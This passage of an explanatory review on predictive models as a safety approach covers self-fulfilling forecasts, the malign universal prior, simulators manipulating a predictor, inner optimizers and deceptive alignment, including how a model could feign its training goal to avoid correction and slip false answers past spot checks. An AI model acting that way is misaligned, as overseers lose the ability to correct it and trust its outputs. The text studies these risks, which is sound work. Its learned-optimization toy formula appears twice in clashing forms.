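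Conditioning on a world where the oracle doesn't exist has a similar problem, because people with an important question would build another oracle. One reader suggested assuming instead that nobody can ever read any oracle's predictions, as if by a law of nature. That would remove the reason to build a replacement, but nobody knows how to train for it. Operators can hide one oracle's answers at random, but they can't create a real world in which every oracle's answers are unreadable. Such a world might still contain good alignment research, but it would be a poor guide to some other questions, such as which policies would delay dangerous AI.

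Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle in the predicted world with a much simpler one that gives fixed probabilities. The forecast then describes how people would react to those probabilities, and the chain stops after one step. Somebody still has to choose the probabilities, and the choice affects the forecast.

A predictor may also have influence through models that resemble it. Suppose two companies have trained nearly identical models, and depositors will read only the second model's forecast about the bank in the earlier example. If the first model treats the second's forecast as fixed, it has no influence. But it may reason that the second model will give the same answer it does. It would then answer 99%, the accurate forecast with the lower expected loss. If the second model reasons the same way, it announces 99% and causes the run. The first model's answer didn't cause anything,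 since nobody read it. Researchers call this reasoning acausal because it relies on a correlation between choices, not on one choice affecting the other. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce models that don't reason like this, but past data can't distinguish them from models that do.

The model may also end up predicting itself when asked about the past, even though a forecast can't change what has already happened. Hubinger and colleagues feared this for models trained on old text, which might predict only histories that end with their own creation. Asking only about the years before developers built the model gives limited protection, because its creation date can vary between predicted histories. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be tolerable if the resulting self-fulfilling prophecies would work only in those other histories, but dangerous if they would also work in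 ours.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users will probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI at all. Excluding malign AIs was enough to avoid a manipulative author, but here even a harmless AI is a problem, since any strong predictor can anticipate this one or resemble it. Excluding harmless AIs too makes the condition less probable, and so more dangerous. It has also become harder since 2023, because recent training text shows people consulting AI systems every day. A present without those systems is now a much stranger world than it was when Hubinger and colleagues wrote.

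### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, the most developed current attempt to build a predictor without goals. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true instead of predicting what somebody would write. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would spread probability over all plausible theories instead of relying on one.

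The design depends on distinguishing "someone wrote X" from "X is true". Suppose 100 web pages state that a treatment works, all copied from one press release. A text predictor continuing another such page will almost certainly say that the treatment works. Scientist AI would treat the pages as evidence about why people wrote them. If it initially gave the treatment a 30% chance of working, and the press release was 90% likely to appear if the treatment works and 45% likely if it doesn't, it should now give the treatment a 46% chance of working. This design would let a user ask about the world directly, which an observation conditional can't do.

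*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data such a predictor would need. Software would turn most documents into records of who claimed what, where and when. Only measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would enter the data as facts. For each claim, the system would also have to consider that the source may have made it because it is true. Training would therefore give the system practice in judging truth, even in fields where the data contain almost no established facts.

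Bengio and colleagues' 2025 plan relies partly on the counterfactual oracle to avoid influencing outcomes. Users would ask what will happen if nobody acts on the answer, and a second copy of the system would judge whether releasing the answer could cause harm. The system would also forget everything between questions. But a question that contradicts the training data has no defined answer, so any answer would satisfy the training objective. Bengio and colleagues would therefore reject impossible premises, and also very improbable ones if harm could result. That rule would block many of the prompts that conditioning depends on, such as one describing a world that banned AI research in 2000.

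The 2026 version adds a rule called consequence-invariance, under which developers may not train or select a predictor based on what happens after its predictions reach the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes. It also rules out releasing several models and keeping whichever forecasts best, the kind of selection that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to exploit their influence. Unlike consequence-blindness, which describes how a finished predictor behaves, consequence-invariance restricts how developers make it.

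The finished predictor can still estimate what would follow from each announcement, but a separate program chooses what to release, using rules that people can inspect. For the bank, the predictor would estimate that announcing a 5% chance of a run leads to a 5% chance, and that announcing 99% leads to a 99% chance. The program could then choose 5% because its rules favour the safer outcome. If no announcement would come true, it would release the one closest to being right. Choosing between fixed points still affects what happens to the bank, but people make that choice openly when they write the rules. That choice is only as good as the predictor's estimates for announcements that nobody has ever made.

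### What the Scientist AI work has shown

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm with too high a probability even behind its safety checks. They group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then:

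chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance is at most 0.1%. If C is a million, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors directly. They support these assumptions with arguments rather than measurements, so the safety claim is only as strong as those arguments.

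The limit also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or misuse of an honest predictor. It measures danger by the best estimate the data support, so a hazard the data don't reveal doesn't count. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor might hold knowledge it can't put into words, which leaves part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge unsolved.

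Much of the system remains to be built. As of 2025, researchers had tried the proposed training methods only on small, specialized theories, never at the scale of leading AI models. The 2026 paper states what the software that separates claims from facts must do but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. The more modest short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would do harm.

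One objection is that the separation might not work in every field. Most writing outside science and mathematics consists of claims, so a system might learn to judge truth in those two fields but not in politics or history. Bengio and colleagues answer that true explanations tend to be simpler, because one fact can account for many people's claims, but they accept that this needs testing. Their argument is least convincing where many people share the same mistake for the same reason.

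Another objection is that an oracle whose plans people follow is effectively an agent. The usual reply is that agents are dangerous because they choose outputs to bring about an outcome, and adjust them if people try to prevent it, whereas an honest forecast doesn't. But a user could recreate this behavior by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and doing it, and Bengio and colleagues say that preventing this will take laws and security as well as technical safeguards. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection. In its example, an AI agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and the surrounding system needs independent checks on both.

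The proof covers one predictor at a time. If two companies each ran a Scientist AI whose forecasts moved the same market, each AI would have to forecast the effect of the other's announcements. Bengio and colleagues leave that case to future work.

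## Predictors that suspect their data are simulated

A predictor that ignores its own influence can still be wrong about where its data come from. It might assign some probability to the data coming from a simulation, a computer model of a world detailed enough to look real from the inside. Its predictions would then depend partly on what the simulation's owners are likely to show it next. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model predicting that whoever runs the simulation suddenly alters the world.

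Suppose a predictor gives a 10% probability to a malign AI having simulated its data, and a user asks for next year's best alignment paper. If the simulation has matched the real world until now, the predictor can't use its data to tell the two apart. In 90% of its answers, it should then write what human researchers would publish, and in the other 10%, what the AI would put into the simulation. An AI willing to run many such simulations could therefore steer the predictor from the far future, or from another universe, without contacting it. As with the malign authors discussed earlier, the AI doesn't have to exist, because the predictor's answers depend on the probability it gives to the simulation.

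Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. "Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from one's own position as an observer, not to the company. The phrase originally described a useful way to control an AI. The EA Forum's entry, which cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines it as a method in which an AI behaves well because it thinks it may be in a simulation whose owners will reward it.

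A predictor might think from the start that its data are likely simulated, for example because it expects a future superintelligence to run many copies of its situation. It might also become suspicious when conditioned on an improbable event, such as a lucky draw from a random number generator, because a simulator could easily arrange one.

### Solomonoff induction

The worry comes from the study of Solomonoff induction, an idealized mathematical rule for predicting the next item in a sequence, such as a string of 0s and 1s. The rule takes every computer program that would output the data seen so far and gives each one a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. It then predicts each possible next item in proportion to the total weight of the programs that output it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* calls Solomonoff induction a theoretical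 ideal for predicting any sequence that a computable process generates.

Suppose the data are a thousand digits, 010101... A program that prints "01" forever might take 20 bits, and one that prints "01" 500 times and then only 0s might take 35 bits. Both fit the data, but the shorter program gets about 33,000 (2^15) times the weight, so the rule assigns a probability close to 1 to the pattern continuing.

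Nobody can apply the rule exactly, because that would mean running every possible program, and some never finish. The weights also depend on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses the usual answers, that computable approximations exist and that the weights for different languages converge as data accumulate. It argues that these answers are in tension with each other. This is a reason not to assume that an approximation behaves like the exact rule.

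### Manipulators inside a short program

In a 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff induction is open to manipulation. The universal prior is the set of weights it starts with. A short program can produce an enormous world, and some of these worlds may contain intelligent beings who want to influence the predictions. Christiano retold the argument about five years later in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, as a story told by such beings. The main steps are:

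1. A short program runs a universe with simple laws, in which a civilization evolves and survives for an extremely long time.
2. Its scientists find that their physics is remarkably simple when written for one particular kind of computer. They take this as a clue that their universe may be one of the programs in somebody's prediction rule.
3. Some of them want to affect the world where that rule is in use, and they devote a tiny part of their resources to it.
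4. They simulate other civilizations to learn who uses such rules and for which important predictions.
5. They reproduce the data that one predictor has already seen, and write them wherever their program might read its output. They might use high-energy physics experiments, the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter, or a quadrillion cameras.
6. Their program's output now matches the predictor's data, so the rule gives it weight. When an important decision comes up, they write whatever serves their aims.

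This can work because the honest explanation of the data is also long. It must contain the laws of our universe and then pick out one collection of text on one planet from everything else that exists. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) points out that Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer inside the world is doing the predicting, so the data could just as well describe the inside of a star. The manipulators save bits on picking out the data because they only imitate data that somebody is using to make decisions.

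The invented numbers below compare the two explanations. The manipulators must divide their effort among many universes and predictors, and each halving of effort reduces their weight as much as one extra bit of program would. Christiano notes that if the probability that they try at all is 1%, that reduces their weight by about 7 bits.

| What the explanation has to specify | Honest program | Manipulators' program |
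|---|---|---|
| Laws of the manipulators' universe | – | 100 bits |
| Rule for reading their signal | – | 50 bits |
| Their choice to try, at 1% | – | 7 bits |
| Laws of our universe | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Where in our universe the data are | 300 bits | 60 bits |
| Total | 800 bits | 717 bits |

The manipulators' program is 83 bits shorter than the honest one, so it has about 10^25 times the weight. But if the laws of their universe took 200 bits to specify instead of 100, their program would be 17 bits longer and have less than a hundred-thousandth of the honest program's weight. Wyeth reduces the dispute to roughly this comparison between the complexity of the manipulators' physics and the number of bits needed to locate our planet and predictor, and nobody knows either number.

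A critic of Christiano's retelling objected that the manipulators can't know how their program produces its output. With 80 output instructions and three possible settings for each, there are about 10^38 combinations, and no experiment inside their universe could reveal the right one. Christiano replied that the honest program has a similar problem, because very few output rules would happen to read a particular camera on Earth. The manipulators can ignore the rules they can't affect and send signals through many of the others at once. This is a good answer to the claim that they would do no better than an ordinary camera, but it explains less convincingly why anyone would spend resources on a project that can never show a result.

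In 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist asked whether the manipulators could understand the prediction rule well enough to control it when they can't run it. The rule has to run their universe along with all the others, so it needs more computing power than their universe can provide. One reply, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that almost any problem can be solved by a range of algorithms, some far more efficient than others. For example, a formula gives the sum of the first billion whole numbers without adding them up. But nobody has found such a shortcut for this rule.

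### Fixed cameras and general inductors

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained model might represent its camera, the process that turns the world into its data. One model might have a fixed, physical account of the camera, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". This account could leave some details uncertain, such as what the developers filtered out, but it would include only physical processes that exist today. Another model might be a general inductor, which infers the most likely source of its data from all possible sources, as Solomonoff induction does.

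A simulated website is a different camera, or data source, from a real one. If the model predicts a fixed set of cameras, it will predict what the real websites show even if it believes that simulated copies of them exist. A general inductor will instead give some weight to what the copies show.

Hubinger and colleagues think a general inductor is probably the simplest way to represent the camera, because a fixed account has to specify which physical processes count. They suggest training a separate small model to turn information about the world into text, and strongly favoring fast computation so that this model would have trouble searching through all possible sources. They doubt that their basic conditioning or training techniques would solve the problem, and expect that people will need tools for inspecting a model's internal workings to be confident of a solution.

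### Why no condition helps

Conditioning on a world with little AI can make an AI author less likely, but conditioning can't make a simulation less likely, because simulators could show the predictor anything the user puts in the prompt. For example, if the user adds a report that physicists have proved we aren't in a simulation, a simulation could contain that report too.

An observation makes it less likely that the predictor's data are simulated only if simulators would show it less often than it occurs in the real world. Simulators who copy our world faithfully would show it equally often, and those who arrange events to suit the user's question would show it more often. Users don't know of any observation that simulators would avoid showing.

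The minimum probability a condition needs to be safe therefore depends on the probability of being in a simulation, as well as on the probability that malign AIs already exist. Training only on old text lowers the minimum set by existing AIs but not the one set by simulations. In the earlier example, this training cut the probability of a malign author from 91% to 9%. If the predictor also assigns a probability of 0.1% to a simulation whose owners would show it the same page, the probability of reading a manipulator's text goes back up to 91%. Hubinger and colleagues note that users could choose more probable conditions, but these give them less control over the world the model predicts.

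### Whether a trained network would reason this way

Language models are not Solomonoff inductors, since they can't search through all programs and training fits a fixed number of parameters to a finite amount of text. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) claims that a more general argument can replace the one based on Solomonoff induction. For the general argument to apply, a predictor may only need to favour simple explanations, leave open where its data come from, and reason well about what other civilizations would do. The differences between language models and Solomonoff inductors therefore weaken the concern but don't refute it.

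A stronger reply is that training doesn't reward using a network's capacity to keep track of simulations. If real and simulated histories match throughout the training data, telling them apart never lowers the log loss. Hubinger and colleagues answer that a network might learn a very general method of searching for explanations, and that search would cover simulations as a side effect. Whether networks learn anything so general is an open question.

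Readers of Wyeth's post also debated a version of the rule that limits the length and running time of programs. This version still guarantees that its total log loss, in bits, exceeds that of any program within the limits by no more than about that program's length. One reader took this as evidence that the limited version is safe. Another replied that a manipulator can predict accurately for any length of time and then lie when it matters.

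If the best honest program is 1,000 bits long, the guarantee limits a predictor's extra loss to about 1,000 bits. Forecasting 99% for an event that really has an even chance adds 5.6 bits of loss if the event doesn't happen, so a predictor could fail this way about 177 times and stay within the limit. The guarantee also covers only predictions that somebody can compare with what happened. Users of conditioning would ask for predictions about hypothetical worlds, which nobody will ever score.

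No experiment has shown a model predicting what simulators would show it, so the case for this hazard rests entirely on argument. The closest observed behaviour is probably Gemini's suspicion that its search results were simulated, but Gemini suspected only that it was in an ordinary test. Language models have also been trained on text about the idea that we live in a simulation, and can write about it when asked, but that doesn't mean they give it any weight when they predict other text.

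The debate has not settled the matter either. LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts since 2018, the newest by Wyeth. Wyeth had been sceptical but came to think the argument has no obvious logical flaw, though Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

### Motives and competing manipulators

The argument depends on several demanding conditions that Wyeth lists. For example, the manipulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have plenty of computing power to spare. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Christiano argues that the attempt takes few resources, so a small minority with this aim might be enough.

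The manipulators' influence may also fade. A hypothesis that predicts an intervention loses weight each time a suitable moment passes without one, and Wyeth argues that such moments become rarer over time. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, replies that simulators could stop a simulation soon after intervening and start another from the real, undisturbed history. Simulations planned for later moments would then keep replacing those the data had ruled out. Wyeth also accepts that the fading could take many years, which would leave the predictor exposed to manipulation at the moments that matter most.

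Different manipulators might want opposite things and cancel each other out. Suppose manipulators have a combined weight of 10%, split evenly between those that forecast 0% and those that forecast 100%. If the true chance of the event is 50%, the combined forecast stays at 50%, but if the true chance is 1%, it becomes 5.9%. Written answers don't cancel, because the user reads a single text, and one text in ten still comes from a manipulator. Christiano adds that manipulators may make bargains early in their history to avoid wasting resources competing with one another.

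### Refusing to be influenced

One of Wyeth's commenters argues that simulators gain nothing from a predictor that would never change its output because of them. A predictor known to refuse might not be worth simulating, much as a person who never pays ransoms is a poor target for kidnappers. The commenter suggests that the problem is more about decisions than beliefs. Another commenter replies that such manipulation doesn't feel like manipulation from the inside, because it only appears as beliefs about what will happen next. The predictor needs beliefs to make any decision, and "somebody is manipulating my beliefs" is also a belief.

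Hubinger and colleagues think it would be very hard to get a model that only predicts to refuse. Refusal would require the model to choose its outputs based on how others will respond to its policy. A consequence-blind predictor ignores those responses, so training a model to resist simulators in this way could remove the protection against self-fulfilling forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues think this training would probably produce something more like an agent, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

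## Goal-directed search arising inside a predictor

A predictor that infers a malign author, brings about its own forecast or takes possible simulators into account still outputs what it expects its data to show. Training doesn't guarantee that a model will do this, because developers reward it for giving high probabilities to the right tokens, and it could do that while pursuing an aim of its own. Careful prompts would not protect against such a model, because a condition changes what the model expects to see but not its aim.

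### Inner optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual terms for this possibility. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that lower the loss. If the network it produces also runs such a search, that network is an inner optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer".

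The inner search may have a different objective from the training process. In an example Evan Hubinger gave on the podcast AXRP, developers train a model on small mazes, rewarding it for reaching the end, which a green arrow always marks. They then put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that learned to reach the end and a model that learned to reach the arrow behave identically in the small mazes, so the developers can't tell from the training results which one they have.

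People can easily mistake a goal that a language model predicts for the model's own. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model wrote that he gave her a lukewarm reference. To write this, it had to represent David's ambition, but that ambition belongs to the character. Likewise, if the model predicted a malign author's text, the malign goals would belong to that author.

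A predictor may also search in order to predict better. To predict the next move in a game between strong chess players, it might work through several possible replies. The objective of this search is accuracy, so in a game between beginners the same model would predict a blunder.

A model with its own goal could use a predictor's abilities to pursue that goal instead. It would choose words for their effects, including on whether developers later change its parameters, and it would predict accurately only while accuracy served its goal.

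### Why a predictor would search at all

*Risks from Learned Optimization* includes a simple model of when training should produce search. Suppose a network faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Training can do a total amount of optimization P, measured by how many times it halves the set of possible behaviours. It can spend this on tuning ready-made responses, or on building a network that does an amount x of optimization itself whenever it runs. If building that network costs f(x), the optimization behind each response is:

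(P − f(x)) / N + x

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) offers a toy model in which training divides a fixed amount of optimization power, P, between tuning responses to each of N kinds of situation and building a search process that works in all of them. If x units go to search, each situation gets (P − x)/N + f(x) units. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is the square root of x. With ten kinds of situation, tuned responses alone get 1,000 units each, and adding the best amount of search raises this only to 1,002.5. With a thousand kinds, tuned responses get 10 units each, whereas a network built entirely for search gets 100. Predicting text from the whole internet involves an enormous variety of situations, which favours search. However, the model ignores any limit on how much a network can compute while it runs.

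There are other arguments both for and against search arising in a predictor. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes is shorter to describe than every turn in one very long maze. People also plan, so a model that predicts them well probably needs some way of representing plans, which it could reuse in its own search. But gradient descent works in small steps, and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. A preference for fast computation also favours stored responses over search.

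Hubinger and colleagues (2023) thought any competent predictor would probably have to do some optimization. A model predicting tomorrow's Alignment Forum can't represent the whole world in equal detail, so it has to select which parts are worth modeling in detail. They accepted that such a model would be an inner optimizer and hoped its objective would be prediction.

### Deceptive alignment

An inner optimizer with a different objective would usually predict worse, and training would correct it, unless it predicted well in order to avoid correction. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a robot rewarded in training for reaching corner A of a small grid, but whose own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot runs five times, and developers adjust it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, the adjustment makes it go to A from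 then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in both training runs, its goal survives and it can reach B three times.

This is deceptive alignment. The 2019 paper lists what it requires:

- The model's goal must extend beyond the next adjustment of its parameters.
- The model must know that training selects for some objective, and roughly what that objective is.
- The model must expect the threat of adjustment to end.

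A deceptively aligned language model would predict its training text accurately. If a laboratory later asked it to predict an alignment textbook from 2050, it could write whatever best served its goal. Adding conditions that make a human author more likely wouldn't help, because the model's beliefs about the author would no longer determine what it wrote.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that deception is the main way a model with a goal unrelated to prediction could do well in pretraining, when developers train a model only to predict text. A non-deceptive model with such a goal would sacrifice some accuracy to it. They also consider agents whose goal is prediction. For example, an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy might give some poor predictions now to make later text easier to predict.

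### Why prediction might be the easiest case

Hubinger and colleagues call prediction the easiest goal they know of to instil safely, mainly because it is simple. They consider two ways training could produce a deceptive model. In the first, the order in which the model learns things matters. The model acquires a rough substitute for the training goal, then comes to understand the real goal before training has made its own goal match. It can then score well by pretending to share the real goal. In the second, the order doesn't matter, and training finds the simplest model that scores well. That model might have a very simple long-term goal and work out what its trainers want only when it needs to.

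Both routes depend on the training goal being hard to learn. Any model that predicts text well needs a detailed model of the world, so the relevant comparison is how much each goal adds to that. "Satisfy human preferences" adds a lot, because the model must store either the preferences themselves or a way to find them in its world model, while "minimize the log loss" adds almost nothing. An honest predictor may therefore be as simple as a deceptive model, and it can learn its goal early.

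Pretraining also scores each token separately, on text that the model can't affect. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that gradient descent should push against long-term goals in this setting. If a model started to care slightly about future tokens, that goal would compete with predicting the current token and raise the loss, but it wouldn't be long-term enough to make deception worthwhile. The model would have to pass through many such goals before it had a reason to deceive anyone.

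This argument is strongest if goals become longer-term gradually. It is weaker if a long-term goal appears all at once or doesn't interfere with prediction. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners also acted as if they valued later rewards, even though their training counted only immediate ones. But their actions affected the situation they faced next, whereas predictions of existing text can't change the text that follows.

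A model also gains little from knowing about itself during pretraining, since most text is unrelated to the model being trained on it. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to delay the self-knowledge a predictor needs for deception, but not indefinitely. Knowing how language models work helps a model predict machine learning papers, the decisions of AI companies and text written by other AIs, and recent training data contain much more of all three. Still, the self-recognition that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured appeared only after pretraining.

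### Where the simplicity argument could fail

"Minimize the log loss" is a complete goal only if the model also has a rule for what counts as its data. During training, the way the developers collected the text determines this. After training, the model has to extend the rule to cases the developers never faced, such as a future in which nobody collects data or several possible data streams exist. A predictor with a fixed camera has to store this rule, but a general inductor doesn't.

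A deceptive model may not need to store a rule for handling its data. It can work out, case by case, which answer would gain it the most power, and during training that will be the accurate one. Hubinger and colleagues worry that "do whatever gets you the most power" might therefore be the shortest description of a model that appears to handle its data correctly. However, a deceptive model must also be able to measure its progress toward its goal. A model whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, needs some rule for counting them in every world it might encounter.

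The invented numbers below show how much these rules matter. They include only the bits each model needs beyond its world model, and each extra bit halves a model's weight, as in Solomonoff induction.

| Training goal | Honest model | Deceptive model | Weight of the deceptive model relative to the honest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy human preferences | 60 bits | 20 bits | About a trillion times |
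| Predict, with no rule for what counts as data | 20 bits | 20 bits | Equal |
| Predict, with a rule for what counts as data | 30 bits | 20 bits | About 1,000 times |
| The same, if the deceptive model also needs a rule for measuring its goal | 30 bits | 30 bits | Equal |

Nobody can measure these lengths in a real network, and gradient descent doesn't weight models in exactly this way. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers keep their data collection as simple as possible, which would shorten the rule an honest predictor needs.

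A researcher who debated the question with Hubinger online thought the simplicity argument was mostly unimportant. The researcher asked why an exact account of how developers gathered text should be simpler than an exact account of how they rated a model's answers. The researcher also doubted that models would represent their objective so precisely before becoming far more capable than humans, but found the arguments from short-sighted training and limited self-knowledge more plausible.

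A further objection is that people pursue long-term goals, so a model that predicts them well must be able to represent long-term planning, even if it only uses this ability to predict. Gradient descent could then produce a deceptive model by connecting this existing ability to the model's own outputs. Hubinger and colleagues think this is especially likely if developers add reward training after pretraining.

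The proposal also makes deception harder to catch, because users can't check predictions about hypothetical worlds against real outcomes. They could mix in questions with known answers, but a deceptive model might recognize them, as models often recognize tests. Even if it doesn't, a model that gives one false answer at random has a 90% chance of avoiding detection when users can check only one answer in ten, and one false answer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Users can still check whether a predicted world changes over time in plausible ways, but Hubinger and colleagues would rather prevent deceptive models from arising than try to contain them.

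### Harmful programs and the limits of the model

A predictor could also cause harm without being deceptive. Suppose a prompt requires it to predict the output of complicated software. If it doesn't know how the software works, it might search internally for a program that reproduces the known outputs, run that program and report the result. The program could be a misaligned AI that fits the known outputs while pursuing a goal of its own, just as a neural network can fit its training data while pursuing one.

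Hubinger and colleagues point out that a pure predictor has no reason to avoid running a program that does goal-directed search, because it evaluates programs only by how well they predict. An agent that shared our goals would have such a reason. The predictor's indifference to anything else, which is attractive in other respects, is a weakness here.

One proposal is to train a model to inspect its own computations for goal-directed search. This works only if the model can detect such searches reliably before it can run them. If the ability to search comes first, developers could keep individual computations small and have the model solve hard problems by writing out many steps. Each step would then be too limited to hold a whole search over programs, and people could read the text passed between steps. This approach would still require each step to predict a trustworthy reasoner.

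A good predictor has to allocate its limited memory and computation. The other failure is that it might treat the outside world as one more resource, and take over computers or rearrange the world to predict better. A pure predictor as Hubinger and colleagues define it wouldn't do this, but training might produce a model that does.

If a model can't reach outside computers, its predictions are the same whether or not it treats those computers as its own. Observing its behaviour would therefore reveal very little about how it treats them, unless researchers could convince it that it had access. Hubinger and colleagues hope either that models naturally draw the boundary between themselves and other computers in the right place, or that researchers can find that boundary by examining the models' internal workings.

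### Optimization learned from next-token prediction

Training on prediction alone can produce a network that optimizes internally. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers predicted sequences of number lists instead of text. In the simplest task, a fixed rule turned each list into the next, plus some random noise. Each sequence had a new random rule, so a network couldn't memorize one and had to infer the rule from the earlier numbers.

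One way to infer a sequence's rule is to run gradient descent on the sequence itself. For the sequence 1, 3, 9, the rule might be that each number is φ times the one before. Starting from φ = 0 with a step size of 0.05, gradient descent moves φ to 1.5, 2.25 and then 2.625, halving the distance to the correct value of 3 at each step. The predicted next number rises from 0 to 13.5, 20.25 and about 23.6, approaching 27. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer layer can carry out one such step, and they looked for this algorithm in trained networks.

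Simplified networks with a single layer matched the proof almost exactly. The trained layer's parameters had the structure given in the proof, and its error was the same as that of one step of gradient descent. With six layers, an expression with 16 parameters per unit reproduced the behaviour of the original 3,200. In standard transformers with seven layers, the error fell with sequence length almost as it did for seven steps of a more elaborate version of the algorithm. This agreement is more convincing because von Oswald and colleagues had tuned that version to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the networks.

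The networks could also use the algorithm on a task they hadn't trained on. They predicted outputs for new inputs more accurately as they saw more example pairs of inputs and outputs, but they did worse than the best standard method.

The objective of this inner search was to fit the numbers already in the sequence, which helped with prediction and had nothing to do with the outside world or later training. The experiment shows that ordinary prediction training can produce an inner optimizer, though this one was harmless. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are far from language and that the phenomenon needs more study outside controlled settings.

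### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggested that a network could play chess well without a built-in search only if it learned something like one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines the network with an explicit search through future moves. They removed the search and kept only the network, which processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

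"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept about 22,500 that the network Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, the paper found a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. It then ran Leela on the original board while replacing the network's internal activity for one square with the activity from the altered board. If the replacement made Leela's answer worse, the original activity for that square had held information Leela needed.

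Replacing the activity for the square where the player's move after next would land lowered the probability of the correct next move from, for example, 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most sensitive other square, leaving aside the changed square and the next move's destination, lowered it only to about 37% on average.

Jenner and colleagues also traced information flowing from the later move's square to the immediate move's square. They cut this connection by setting to zero just one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how Leela passes information between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less. In positions where Leela had found a single best line, a simple probe could also read the player's following move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

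The puzzles were deliberately unusual, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. The paper also found evidence that Leela considers several lines of play. This is closer to a search that compares alternatives, although the behaviour varied greatly from position to position.

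Look-ahead doesn't always decide what Leela plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network found partway through its computation but then abandoned. It attributes these failures to learned move preferences that override the look-ahead. Finding something like a search inside a predictor therefore wouldn't by itself show that the search controlled the predictor's output.

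Leela was also trained to choose good moves, not to predict text. The chess results show that a network can learn to look ahead within a single forward pass. This makes planning inside a language model more plausible, but it doesn't show that a network trained on text would acquire a goal of its own.

### Looking for hidden goals

It is easy to get a language model to write about a secret goal. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its reply, a thought about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and planned to keep this hidden. They think it extremely implausible that Claude's training would have produced this goal, a common example in writing about dangerous AI. The model was most likely predicting what a scheming AI character would say.

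*What secret goals does Claude think it has?* repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.5 and collected 100 replies, only 13% of which involved paperclips. A single hidden goal should produce more consistent answers, although a deceptive model might lie about its goal. Both tests used assistants that had received further training, so they provide little evidence about base models.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined base models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on text that included different amounts of writing about how AIs behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered a measure of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. This shows that pretraining text strongly affects how a model predicts an AI will act, but a pure predictor would show the same effect. *Alignment Pretraining* leaves to later work whether such text also makes a model less likely to acquire a goal and protect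 it during further training.

According to *On the functional self of LLMs*, base models have no reason to identify with any of the people or processes whose text they predict. This is a plausible default, but it is based on an argument about what training rewards, not on measurements of what any model contains.

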